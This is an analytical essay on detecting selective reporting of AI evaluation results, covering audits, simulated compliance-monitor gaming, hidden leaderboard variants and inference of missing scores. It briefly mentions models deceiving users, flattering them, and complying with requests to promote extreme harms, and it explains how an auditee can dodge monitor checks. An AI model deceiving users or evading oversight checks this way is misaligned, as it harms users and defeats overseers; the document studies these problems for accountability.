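The tracker also has a declared list of 17 indicators. They cover reward hacking, prompt injection, chemical and biological misuse, manipulative design and several other subjects, but a model could behave badly in ways that none of them measures. Developers now know what the tracker tests and can concentrate on improving those results. Its main advantage over a system card is that someone other than the developer chose the list. Readers could still ask Gray Swan whether it built other benchmarks and dropped them after seeing the scores.

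### From bad behaviour to a withheld result

Finding a bad behaviour does not show that the developer knew about it. Suppose an audit shows that the hypothetical developer's model often deceives users. The developer ran five deception evaluations and published none of them, so it may well have known. But the developer with the identical declared record, which ran only the 12 evaluations it published, never tested for deception. If its model behaved the same way, the audit would give the same result. Failing to look for evidence of deception may be just as dangerous as concealing it, but it is not selective reporting.

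An audit therefore approaches the three findings from an unusual direction. It suggests what an unfavourable result would have looked like before anyone has established that the developer had such a result. To turn a bad behaviour into a finding of selective reporting, a reviewer would need evidence of several further facts:

- **The developer ran a relevant test before it published its report.** A run log, a contractor's invoice or a former employee could establish this.
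- **The test covered the same version of the model under similar conditions.** An auditor who switches off safety filters or writes a hostile system prompt may see behaviour that the developer's test would not have produced.
- **The developer's own result was unfavourable.** The reviewer needs the score or the transcripts, since the developer may have run a weaker test and found nothing.
- **The developer left the result out because of what it showed.** One sign would be a habit of publishing the same test whenever the result was good.

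Some behavioural findings make it more likely that the developer knew about a problem, even without these documents. A developer would be unlikely to miss misbehaviour that occurs in most ordinary conversations, but could easily miss a behaviour that appears only when a user claims to work at a particular company. Knowledge is also more likely when the developer and the outside tester use the same tool. Anthropic, for example, has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an outsider ran Petri's public seeds on a new Claude model and found frequent deception that its system card did not mention, Anthropic would probably have seen similar transcripts, and a reviewer could request those transcripts specifically.

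In its response to the 2025 exchange, OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its own research priorities, and that its work on harmful requests had already produced improvements in GPT-5. This suggests that OpenAI knew its earlier models were too willing to help with misuse. But it does not show that OpenAI had a particular unfavourable result for GPT-4.1 when it launched the model without a system card, or that it left out the card because of such a result.

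## Whether an omission leaves a trace in the declared record

A behavioural audit produces new evidence about a model, but many reviewers have no such evidence and must look for signs of an omission in what the developer has published. If two developers publish identical records of the same 12 evaluations, but one ran 40 and the other ran only those 12, reviewers who rely only on those records must reach the same verdict on both.

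A reviewer who accuses both developers wrongly accuses the one that ran 12 evaluations, while a reviewer who clears both fails to catch the one that ran 40. A more careful reader or a more powerful AI model would face the same problem.

### The error that no rule can avoid

A reviewer could also decide at random, or sometimes decline to give a verdict. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) works out how much this can help. The paper studies whether an update to an AI agent will stay safe after deployment, not whether a developer has omitted results, so applying its theorem to omissions is an inference. However, the proof does not depend on what the hidden fact is.

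Suppose a rule clears a developer with probability p, accuses it with probability q and abstains with probability r. The records are identical, so the same three probabilities apply to both developers. Clearing is a mistake for the developer that withheld results, and accusing is a mistake for the other. The two error rates are therefore p and q, which add up to 1 − r, and the larger must be at least half of that:

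max(p, q) ≥ (1 − r)/2

A rule that never abstains will be wrong about one of the developers at least half the time, and a rule that abstains 20% of the time will be wrong about one of them at least 40% of the time. Only a rule that always abstains avoids the error, and it detects nothing. Behera and Payal present this as an application of a standard statistical principle.

Knowing how common withholding is would make a reviewer's judgments more accurate on average, but the reviewer still couldn't tell which of the developers with the same record had withheld results. If 90% of them had, a reviewer who accused them all would falsely accuse the honest 10%.

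Behera and Payal also built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, each with a safe and a harmful version that looked the same to an auditor. Over 50 updates per pair, nine decision rules never treated the two versions differently. The researchers had made the auditor's 13,600 inputs identical for both versions, so this result was guaranteed and mainly confirms that no hidden information leaked.

Fresh data on harm after deployment solved a problem that further analysis of the old data could not, but the auditor sometimes needed a great deal of it. With 20,000 observations per deployment, the monitor met the study's standard for correct decisions on all 272 safe and all 272 harmful versions. In a harder test that varied the size of the effect, the rarity of the affected group and the share of missing data, only four of 18 combinations met the standard for reliability within 20,000 observations.

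### Gaming a compliance monitor

Regulators often have a little more than the record, because they can check some of a company's reports against the facts. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated how a company might exploit the gaps between such checks. The company reports a rate in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The auditor checks some of the rounds, learns the true rate in those, and flags the report if it differs from the truth by more than

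1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the reported rate and n is the number of cases behind it. This margin allows for chance variation, which is larger in small samples. At a reported rate of 0.5, the margin is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100. If the company inflates its rate by 0.05, the auditor catches it with 1,000 cases and misses it with 100. The auditor would need at least 385 cases to catch it.

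The company can therefore escape detection in two ways. In what Burnat and Davidson call a coverage failure, the company misreports only in rounds that the auditor does not check. In a granularity failure, the auditor checks a misreported round, but the company has used so few cases that the false figure fits inside the margin. Burnat and Davidson tested five audit policies against these tactics and against a company that inflates every report by 0.05.

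| Audit policy | Inflates every report | Inflates only unchecked reports | Inflates reports based on 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| A check every third round | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Four checks at random, on dates the company knows | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| A check every third round, with a minimum of 500 cases | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Two checks, then every round after a suspicious gap | Caught | Missed | Missed |

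No policy caught a company that knew which rounds the auditor would check. When the auditor kept the random dates secret, the company had to misreport blindly or guess the dates, and the auditor caught it either way in all 30 simulated runs. An AI developer that knows reviewers will examine only its declared categories is in a similar position to the company that knows the dates. It can report accurately on those categories and leave its bad results in undeclared ones.

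The minimum sample size is the only check in the table that works from the report alone. It catches the small sample, but it would also flag an honest company that had only 100 cases. Behera and Payal describe the same trade-off. Every other successful check required the auditor to know the true rate, and a reviewer of a system card has no equivalent knowledge of a result that the developer never mentioned.

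One of the simulated tactics closely resembles selective reporting. In each round the company calculates five defensible versions of its rate and reports the highest, which inflates the figure by 0.045 on average. When the auditor checked every third round, it caught this after an average of 2.7 rounds. But the auditor's margin flags about 5% of honest reports by chance, so four checks would wrongly flag nearly one honest company in five. Widening the margin to correct for this kept the false-alarm rate at or below 6.5% but delayed detection to an average of 4.2 rounds.

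Burnat and Davidson chose the simulation's numbers to produce each type of failure and did not fit them to any real company. The simulation also leaves out fines, profits and reputation. It therefore shows how an audit can fail, but not how often companies use these tactics or whether companies would gain from them.

### Cherry-picked explanations

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether selection makes what is disclosed look odd, though they studied counterfactual explanations rather than benchmark results. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for a model to reach a different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have led to approval. Many explanations can be valid at once, so the lender could give that one and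 hide another showing that changing only the applicant's gender would also have led to approval.

The researchers generated explanations for 500 people in a standard dataset, 100 times with no restrictions and 100 times with sensitive features such as sex and marital status off limits, to imitate a lender that hides them. They then paired the runs and compared how many features the explanations changed, a common measure of quality where fewer is better. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run scored better. The software stops at the first valid explanation it finds, so narrowing the search sometimes leads it to a simpler one.

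An auditor who saw all 200 runs might notice that the restricted ones usually did no better. But an auditor normally sees one run, and random variation between runs was often larger than the effect of the restriction. A reviewer of 12 good benchmark scores has the same difficulty, although later statistical attempts to infer missing scores use more than a single quality measure.

Access to the lender's code can help an auditor expose a false claim, but an auditor who checks too few cases may still miss it. In one example, the lender claimed to have chosen the explanations closest to each applicant's details. The auditor reran the code and found closer ones, which showed that the claim was false. In another, the lender claimed to prefer explanations that changed the fewest features. The first ten cases were consistent with this claim, but eight of the first 100 were not. An auditor who drew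 ten of those 100 cases at random would have a 42% chance of missing all eight.

Even an auditor who reproduces every explanation cannot rule out that the lender tried other runs and never disclosed them. Rerunning benchmarks to check published scores has the same limitation. Hinns and colleagues conclude that setting rules beforehand offers better protection than looking for signs of selection afterwards, which is also the argument for preregistration.

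They identify one situation in which the record can be enough. Suppose a lender says it uses a simple linear model, which adds up a weighted score for each feature. If its explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men, no such model could have produced them, so the lender must have left something out of its account. Similarly, if a system card mentions "our five refusals tests" but gives one result, a reader can tell from the card alone that four results are missing. However, a careful developer would avoid this contradiction by not stating the number of tests.

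### Clean audits and incomplete documents

Automated checks of documentation can also miss omissions. The software that fills in benchmark descriptions for *Evaluation Cards* checks whether each entry is accurate but not whether it is comprehensive, so an accurate entry can pass even if it omits the most important information. *Evaluation Cards* also warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof that the evaluation itself was good.

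Mistakes in an audit can also produce reassuring scores. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the errors they made while checking five safety benchmarks on two small models. One benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to less stereotyped ones. In their first version, the software marked the stereotyped sentence as the right answer. A model from Mistral scored 0.99, which looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that the model preferred the stereotype almost every time.

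Another check changed the labels on the answer options to see whether scores changed. On two benchmarks the new labels never reached the scoring software, so a stable score would have looked like evidence that the test was robust. The team introduced another bug while fixing this one. A reader who saw only the final numbers could not have told whether the audit had found no problem or had failed to test for one.

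None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed Li and colleagues' full checklist, but this is not evidence against the benchmarks, because the team had proposed but not yet implemented two of the six checks. The study covers only one case, and the errors were accidental. It bears on selective reporting because an audit report is also a declared record. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a history of the faults they found and fixed, because a reader cannot reconstruct that history from the results.

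Reviewers can also wrongly count information as missing if they read only some of the documents a developer has published. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, looked for information about how developers had built 26 code-writing models, covering 20 subjects such as workers' pay, consent and carbon emissions. An AI model scored each document from 0 to 5 for how specific and checkable its information was, and matched human scorers exactly in about 76% of cases. The average score was 1.77 for the model cards alone and 2.82 for the cards together with the documents they referred to. Including those documents filled more than a third of the apparent gaps, reducing the share of subjects with no information from 55% to 34%.

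Reading only the cards also distorted comparisons between releases. Xu and colleagues found 14 large declines in disclosure and 7 large improvements when they counted only the cards, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when they included the other documents. A reviewer who read only the cards would have wrongly concluded that developers had, on balance, become less open.

The cards can also hide a real decline in reporting. None of the cards for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gives emissions, so someone reading only the cards would see no change between releases. The linked technical reports give about 70 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the first OLMo and 154 tonnes for OLMo 2, but no figure for OLMo 3. Someone who reads all the reports can see the omission, but it does not establish that the institute measured OLMo 3's emissions and withheld the figure.

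Following references can also mislead a reader, because a linked document may describe a different model. The card for the largest StarCoder2 model links to a paper that gives emissions only for the two smaller versions. A reader who saw that the paper covered emissions, but did not check for which models, would think it included the largest one.

### What can break the tie

The two hypothetical developers have identical records because the example says so. Real developers have earlier releases, competitors and former employees, and one that withholds results may leave a different record from one that does not. The difference need not be large to be useful. Suppose that 30% of developers that withhold results leave a visible gap, and that 10% of other developers leave one for innocent reasons. If their records are otherwise alike, the difference between the two rates, d, is 0.2, and the minimum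 error in the worse case falls to

(1 − r − d)/2

With r at 0.2, this is 30% instead of 40%. If half of all developers withhold results, finding a gap raises the probability that a developer has done so from 50% to 75%. Finding no gap lowers it only to 44%, so a record without visible gaps is weak evidence of full disclosure.

The possible sources of a difference do not all support the same finding.

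| Evidence | A result is missing | It is unfavourable | The developer withheld it for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer drops a test it used for its last model | Possible | More likely if the last score was poor | No |
| The developer breaks a promise or custom of reporting | Possible | No | No |
| Rivals report a test that the developer does not | Weak evidence | No | No |
| A footnote or an inconsistent comparison | Sometimes proof | Sometimes | Weak evidence |
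| An outsider runs the test and gets a bad score | No | Shows what a result might have been | No |
| An insider or internal document | Can prove it | Can prove it | Can prove it |

A dropped test is easiest to notice when the developer has already published a bad score on it. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on MRCR, a test of finding details in very long texts, compared with 91.9% for Opus 4.6. If Anthropic left MRCR out of a later system card, readers would know which score to request and would have some reason to expect a poor one. They would have no such clue if a developer had never published a score on the test.

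A test may also be absent for an innocent reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card says the company introduced harder tests of prohibited content because models had come close to the top score on its earlier ones. If that is right, the old results would probably have been favourable. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic skipped some manual tests of the model because it had already assessed the more capable Claude Mythos. Anthropic never produced those results, so they do not satisfy even the first finding.

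Readers can tell that a whole document is missing if the developer promised to publish it. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking commitments it had made to governments. Google later published a report on the model, so at least part of the gap was a delay. The missing model card did not show which tests Google had run or what the results were.

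Outsiders also have to notice the omission. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025 without public safety results, was for at least two months the best model at biology tasks that could also help someone cause harm. The post says that the wider safety community largely overlooked the missing results. Its writers had assumed that the three leading US developers would publish something like a model card for every frontier model.

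Rivals' reports show what a developer could have included. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's card lacks many things that Anthropic's cards contain. Reed and colleagues found that each of the three reports they examined had useful details that the other two lacked. But companies run different tests, so one may publish a result that another never produced. A reviewer can use a rival's card to draw up questions, but the differences alone do not show that a developer concealed results.

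Comparisons within a single document can reveal more. In its October 2026 reports on Gemini 4 Argon, Google compared the new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others. thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the choice of measures ensured that Argon always won, most clearly on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. A reader can list the comparisons Google left out and ask for them. The consistent direction of the choices is some evidence of motive, but that evidence would be stronger if the missing comparisons favoured the older models.

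Other inconsistencies are evidence of weak reasoning, not of missing results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* praises the card's candour but finds that some of its reassuring conclusions rest on evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt. Readers could spot this because Anthropic had published those findings. If Anthropic had omitted them, the card would have looked more consistent.

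Footnotes can confirm or dispel a suspicion of selective reporting. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those at launch. Without that warning, a reader who noticed a changed score would have had reason to suspect that OpenAI had replaced an inconvenient figure. Anthropic explained that it left o3-pro out of its 2025 tests of OpenAI's models because the model did not work with Anthropic's testing tools. Both explanations come from the developers, but they are specific enough for an outsider with access to the models to check.

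An independent test can produce an unfavourable result when the developer has published none. The research organisation FAR.AI asked models to persuade people to support extreme harms such as mass murder and human trafficking. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than 10% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. A developer running a similar test internally would be unlikely to miss failure on this scale, but the result is not evidence that Google ran such a test.

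Insiders may know which unreported tests a developer ran, what the scores were and why it left them out. When LeCun discussed Llama 4 in an interview, he gave a motive that readers could not have established from Meta's announcement, though a former executive's memory or grievances can colour such an account. A dated message in which someone proposes dropping a test after seeing its score would be better evidence than either the announcement or the interview.

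## Whether a published best score shows how many model variants were tried

Unlike dropping a benchmark, publishing only the best result from several hidden variants affects the published score, because the best of many scores is usually a little too high. A reader might therefore hope to infer from a suspiciously good score how many variants were tried.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

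A benchmark score is an estimate based on a limited set of questions. A model that would answer 80% of all such questions correctly will score slightly above or below 80% on any particular set, depending on luck. If p is the model's true accuracy and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy on 1,319 questions, the size of a popular school mathematics benchmark called GSM8K, this is 1.1 percentage points.

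Suppose a developer trains 27 variants, each with a true accuracy of 80%. Some will score above 80% because of the questions they happen to get. If each variant's luck is independent of the others', the best of the 27 scores will on average be about 2.0 standard errors, or 2.2 points, too high. The developer can then publish a genuine score of 82.2%, although none of its variants is better than 80%.

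In practice the variants share some of their luck, because they all answer the same questions and variants of one model tend to get the same ones wrong. An easy set of questions raises all 27 scores together, so the developer gains from picking the best score only through luck that differs between variants. If the variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.46, this factor is √0.54, or 0.73, and the gain falls from 2.2 points to about 1.6.

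| Equally good variants tried | Average gain, independent errors | Average gain, correlation 0.46 | Average gain, correlation 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 27 | 2.2 points | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |

A reader can't determine the gain from the published score, because a single model with a true accuracy of 82.2% would produce the same score. Even a reader who knew the exact gain would struggle to infer the number of variants tried, since a gain of 0.9 points could come from five variants with a correlation of 0.46 or from 100 with a correlation of 0.90.

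A high rank can also exaggerate a model's quality even when no developer has hidden anything. If many similar models compete on a leaderboard, those near the top were probably lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this effect made one model's score 0.9 points too high, and lowers it to 78.3%. Keeping the questions private does not prevent the problem, because it comes from sampling noise, not from models having seen the questions.

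### Finding hidden variants on LMArena

The best-documented case of hidden variants comes from LMArena, now called Arena (not Gray Swan's contest platform of the same name). The site scores models using votes between two anonymous models' answers, and it calls each vote a battle. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

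Most of this data did not help find private tests, because the leaderboard's operators appeared to remove battles with unreleased models before sharing their records. So the researchers collected their own. From January to March 2025, a program started about 150 battles a day on the site and asked the anonymous models "Who are you?" It then asked something easy, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the program should not have affected the rankings.

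In 5,864 battles, the researchers attributed 64 private models to ten providers but could not attribute another 14. They traced ten to Google, seven to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which tested them in the weeks before it launched Llama 4. In a smaller search of the site's leaderboard for models that handle images, they found 16 more from Meta, bringing its total to 43. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

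Asking a model who made it is an imperfect way to identify its developer. One variant, "kronus", named Meta in 73 responses, but "unicorn-engine-4" did so in only one. LMArena's own experimental routing models usually gave their name as ChatGPT. Singh and colleagues published the code names and sample answers so that providers could correct mistakes. In a later reply, LMArena disputed several of their claims but not the count of Meta's variants.

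The published rankings had contained at most a hint of testing with multiple variants. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI replaced it on 20 November, and Google returned to the top with another model the next day. Singh and colleagues thought a provider was unlikely to lead twice in one week unless it was testing several variants at once. This was a reason to investigate, but the rankings could not have shown how many variants there were. They counted the variants using live battles, which a reviewer of the declared scores would not have examined.

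The discovery nearly establishes the first of the three findings, that results are missing. Meta tested variants whose scores never became public, although it may have withdrawn some before they had enough votes for a stable score. Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores, so they could not confirm that the unpublished scores were worse or that Meta chose its public entry by score. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public in second place.

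### How much private testing raises a score

Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores, so they used a simulation to estimate the benefit. They simulated variants with an average true score of 1200 and found that publishing the best of 20 raised the expected score by about 50 points. On LMArena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of its battles. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of 100 points from ten variants, which does not match the main text or appendix.

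Arena replied that the benefit was much smaller, at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width and mixed luck in the votes with real differences between variants. A developer that uses the leaderboard to find a better model has gained something real, and Arena considers this part of what a benchmark is for.

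Singh and colleagues separate these effects in their appendix. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and they estimate that the best of 50 identical variants would gain 17.7 points from luck alone. Their formula uses an approximation that overestimates the gain. The exact average for the best of 50 is about 14 points, which is closer to Arena's 11. If the variants' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated gain rises to about 56. But around nine-tenths of that gain is real, meaning that voters would continue to prefer the chosen variant.

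Arena is therefore right that most of the simulated 50 points need not be inflation, but its argument does less to justify keeping the other scores private. A developer that tests 27 variants has more chances both to get a lucky score and to find a variant that voters like, and readers who see one score cannot tell that it tested so many. Finding a better variant also does little for the public if the developer releases a different version, as Meta did with Llama 4.

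Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

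Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, and it fits the researchers' argument, because a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from this noise. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference. The experiment shows that selection can change a model's rank, but two pairs are too few to estimate the average benefit reliably.

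### What Arena's rules require now

Arena's other defence was that the effect of luck shrinks as new people vote. Suppose the top-scoring of 27 identical variants starts with 3,000 votes and a score about 13 points too high. After another 3,000 votes on the released model, the original votes make up only half the total, so the average inflation falls to roughly 6 points. Further votes eventually correct the score, but a company can advertise the higher figure on launch day.

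In its reply, Arena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) had adopted a broader rule, under which any model that had been tested anonymously would have a preliminary score until it received enough new votes after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, keeps this rule, as does its more recent *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

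The broader rule protects better against inflated scores but reveals less about how many variants a provider tried. Under the original plan, a provisional mark would have meant that the provider had tried more than ten variants. Now the same mark appears whether the provider tested one model or 27.

Providers may still test several variants before release, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its score settles, but they cannot stop a test of a model that is already public. To get a leaderboard score during an early release, a provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. This addresses the kind of switch Meta made. None of the rules requires Arena or the provider to publish the number of private variants or their scores. Singh and colleagues had asked for both, along with a public limit, such as three variants at a time.

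Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Equal access would make the competition fairer but would not show readers how many attempts produced a particular score.

### Turning the question round

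A reviewer who cannot find out how many variants a developer tried can still ask how many it would take to undermine the developer's claim. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) takes this approach and compares it to a method that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1979. Rosenthal asked how many unpublished studies with null results would have to exist to overturn a published finding.

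Yang and Chen consider a developer that claims its model beats a particular rival. They define z as the model's published lead divided by the standard error of that lead. For a single model, a common standard is to accept the claim if z is above 1.645, which would happen 5% of the time by chance if the model were exactly as good as its rival. If the developer picked the best of several variants, z would pass 1.645 by chance more often. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% then requires a higher threshold, about 2.9 for 27 independent tries.

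The threshold need not rise as far when variants make similar mistakes. Twenty-seven exact copies of a model would all get the same score on the same questions, so choosing the best would gain nothing and the 27 tries would count as one. If the variants' luck were completely unrelated, the tries would count as 27. Real variants fall in between because they share much, but not all, of their luck. Yang and Chen express this as the number of independent tries that would require the same threshold.

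| Correlation between the 27 variants | Threshold for z | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

These figures assume that each variant has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival. They show how 27 tries can be equivalent to anywhere from 5 to 19 independent ones.

For each correlation between variants that a reviewer is willing to assume, the sensitivity curve gives the largest number of hidden variants at which the claim would still pass. The correlation has to be the lowest between any two variants, not the average. A developer could have 26 near-copies and one very different variant, and the high average would hide the extra chance of a high score that the different variant provides.

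Yang and Chen calculated the curve for the top-ranked model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models on six benchmarks. The model's lead over the next provider's model had a z of 2.61. A stricter calculation also allows for errors in the estimates of the standard error and the correlation with the rival, because choosing the winner can distort those too.

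| Assumed lowest correlation | Variants the claim survives, basic calculation | Variants the claim survives, stricter calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

With 27 variants, the claim would hold only if their lowest correlation were at least 0.69 under the basic calculation and 0.85 under the stricter one.

### The correlation nobody can see

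A reviewer cannot measure this correlation, because the losing variants are private. Yang and Chen measured it in 12 families of related public models and found average correlations between 0.66 and 0.86, with a low of 0.57 between any two members of a family. Among 80 variants they trained themselves, the typical correlation was only 0.42 to 0.58 in families trained on example answers, but 0.81 in a family trained on preferences between answers. They had no private families from leading developers to study. An outsider who does not know how a company trained its variants therefore has little basis for choosing a value.

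The correlation also depends on how the leaderboard calculates its scores. In one family of five small models, it was 0.90 across the pooled questions from two benchmarks, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The pooled figure is higher because most of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the variants usually agreed. MMLU adds little sampling noise to the average because it has 14,042 questions. About 91% of that noise came from GSM8K, which supplied only 8.6% of the questions and on which the variants often disagreed. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by an average of benchmark scores, so 0.46 is the relevant figure if the noise comes from the choice of individual questions.

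Even that figure depends on the choice of random sample. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the random sample, instead of its individual questions, the correlation for the same five models rose from 0.46 to 0.92. A reviewer could defend either choice, but the two would give very different estimates of how much trying 27 variants raises the best score.

Shared luck offers much less protection against inflated best scores on Arena, because models take part in different battles and a lucky set of votes for one variant does little for another. Yang and Chen analysed 135,632 public battles and found correlations close to zero between scores from the same provider. Each hidden variant therefore raises the expected best score almost as much as an independent attempt would. The experimental Llama 4 variant was in the top ten of their reconstructed ranking, but its lead over the next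 model had a z of only 1.0, which would not be statistically significant even if Meta had tested no other variants.

### An audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen then ranked 395 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard and compared the 394 pairs of neighbours, each from different providers. For each pair, they tested whether the higher-ranked model's lead was large enough to support the claim that its provider had the better model. In 391 pairs the lead was too small, even assuming the provider had tried only one variant. The median z was 0.17, about a tenth of the required level.

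Neighbours in a ranking of 395 models tend to have very similar scores, and the test had too few questions to separate them. The 391 failures to separate neighbours therefore do not show that 391 providers cheated, or that the lower-ranked models were just as good. Nor are they independent pieces of evidence, since most models appear in two pairs. Models far apart in the ranking would be easier to tell apart. For most neighbouring ranks, the published lead means little whether or not there were hidden variants.

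Hidden selection could change the verdict only for the remaining three claims. One, with a z of 1.81, fails if the provider tried three or more variants. The verdict on the top-ranked model's claim depends on the assumed correlation. The third claim, with a z of 3.26, passes a cruder correction for 27 variants that is valid whatever the correlation, although Yang and Chen could not assess it with their own method at their main assumed values. On the leaderboard's second version, they found a claim with a z of 3.01 that passed every correction they reported for it at 27 variants.

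They took the number 27 from Meta's tests on LMArena and have no evidence that any provider on the Open LLM Leaderboard privately tested that many variants. The leaderboard's public history lists 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations, an average of six each, and 3.2% of the organisations submitted at least 27 models. But the organisations chose which models to submit, often for unrelated projects, so the totals do not show how many variants were tried to get any one score.

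The calculation also assumes that the developer chose its variants before seeing their scores. Developers often improve a model by using each result to design the next variant, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for the number of variants and a record of how they fixed the set beforehand, which is a form of preregistration.

Without that information, the curve shows how much hidden selection there could have been with the claim still holding, but not whether any took place. Yang and Chen say that a failed claim does not show that secret testing took place.

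## Whether missing results can be inferred from published ones

If a developer leaves a benchmark out of its report, readers may be able to estimate the missing score from the ones it published. Models that do well on graduate-level science questions usually do well at mathematics and programming too, so a few scores can reveal a good deal about the rest.

### Why scores predict one another

A model's results on different tests are related, so a few numbers can describe most of the variation in them. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, found that two numbers per model, called factors, captured 90% of the variation in 5,452 models' scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU. A more varied collection of 118 models and 114 benchmarks needed eight factors.

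*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simplifies further and gives each model a single number for its capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

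The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and it predicted scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data. Where it did not, the errors varied by company. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Someone who estimated a Claude model's GeoBench score from its general capability alone would therefore guess too high.

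### How BenchPress fills the gaps

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a tool called BenchPress that estimates missing scores. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. This table has 11,172 cells, of which they could fill 2,604, or 23.3%. BenchPress estimates the others in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.
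2. It rescales each benchmark so that its known scores have the same average and spread as those of every other benchmark.
3. It fits a formula to the known scores and uses it to predict the unknown ones.
4. It converts the predictions back to the original scales.

The formula in the third step is

prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The model offset reflects how well the model does on the benchmarks where it has scores, and the benchmark offset reflects how high models tend to score on that benchmark. The last two terms allow for models that are better at some kinds of task than others. The two u values belong to the model and the two v values to the benchmark.

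Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two terms because adding more made the predictions worse. They also analysed blocks of the table with no gaps, where two factors explained over 90% of the variation between models. The small size of these blocks makes that result less impressive. One had 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five factors are always enough to explain all the differences between six models. In the completed table, the first factor tracks general capability, and the second separates groups of benchmarks, such as coding from competition mathematics.

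Predicting hidden scores is a better test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. On a larger table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the error was 4.43 points.

A reviewer is more likely to be interested in a newly released model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 27 such models. They fitted the formula using only older models, then predicted each new model's other scores from the few they revealed. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

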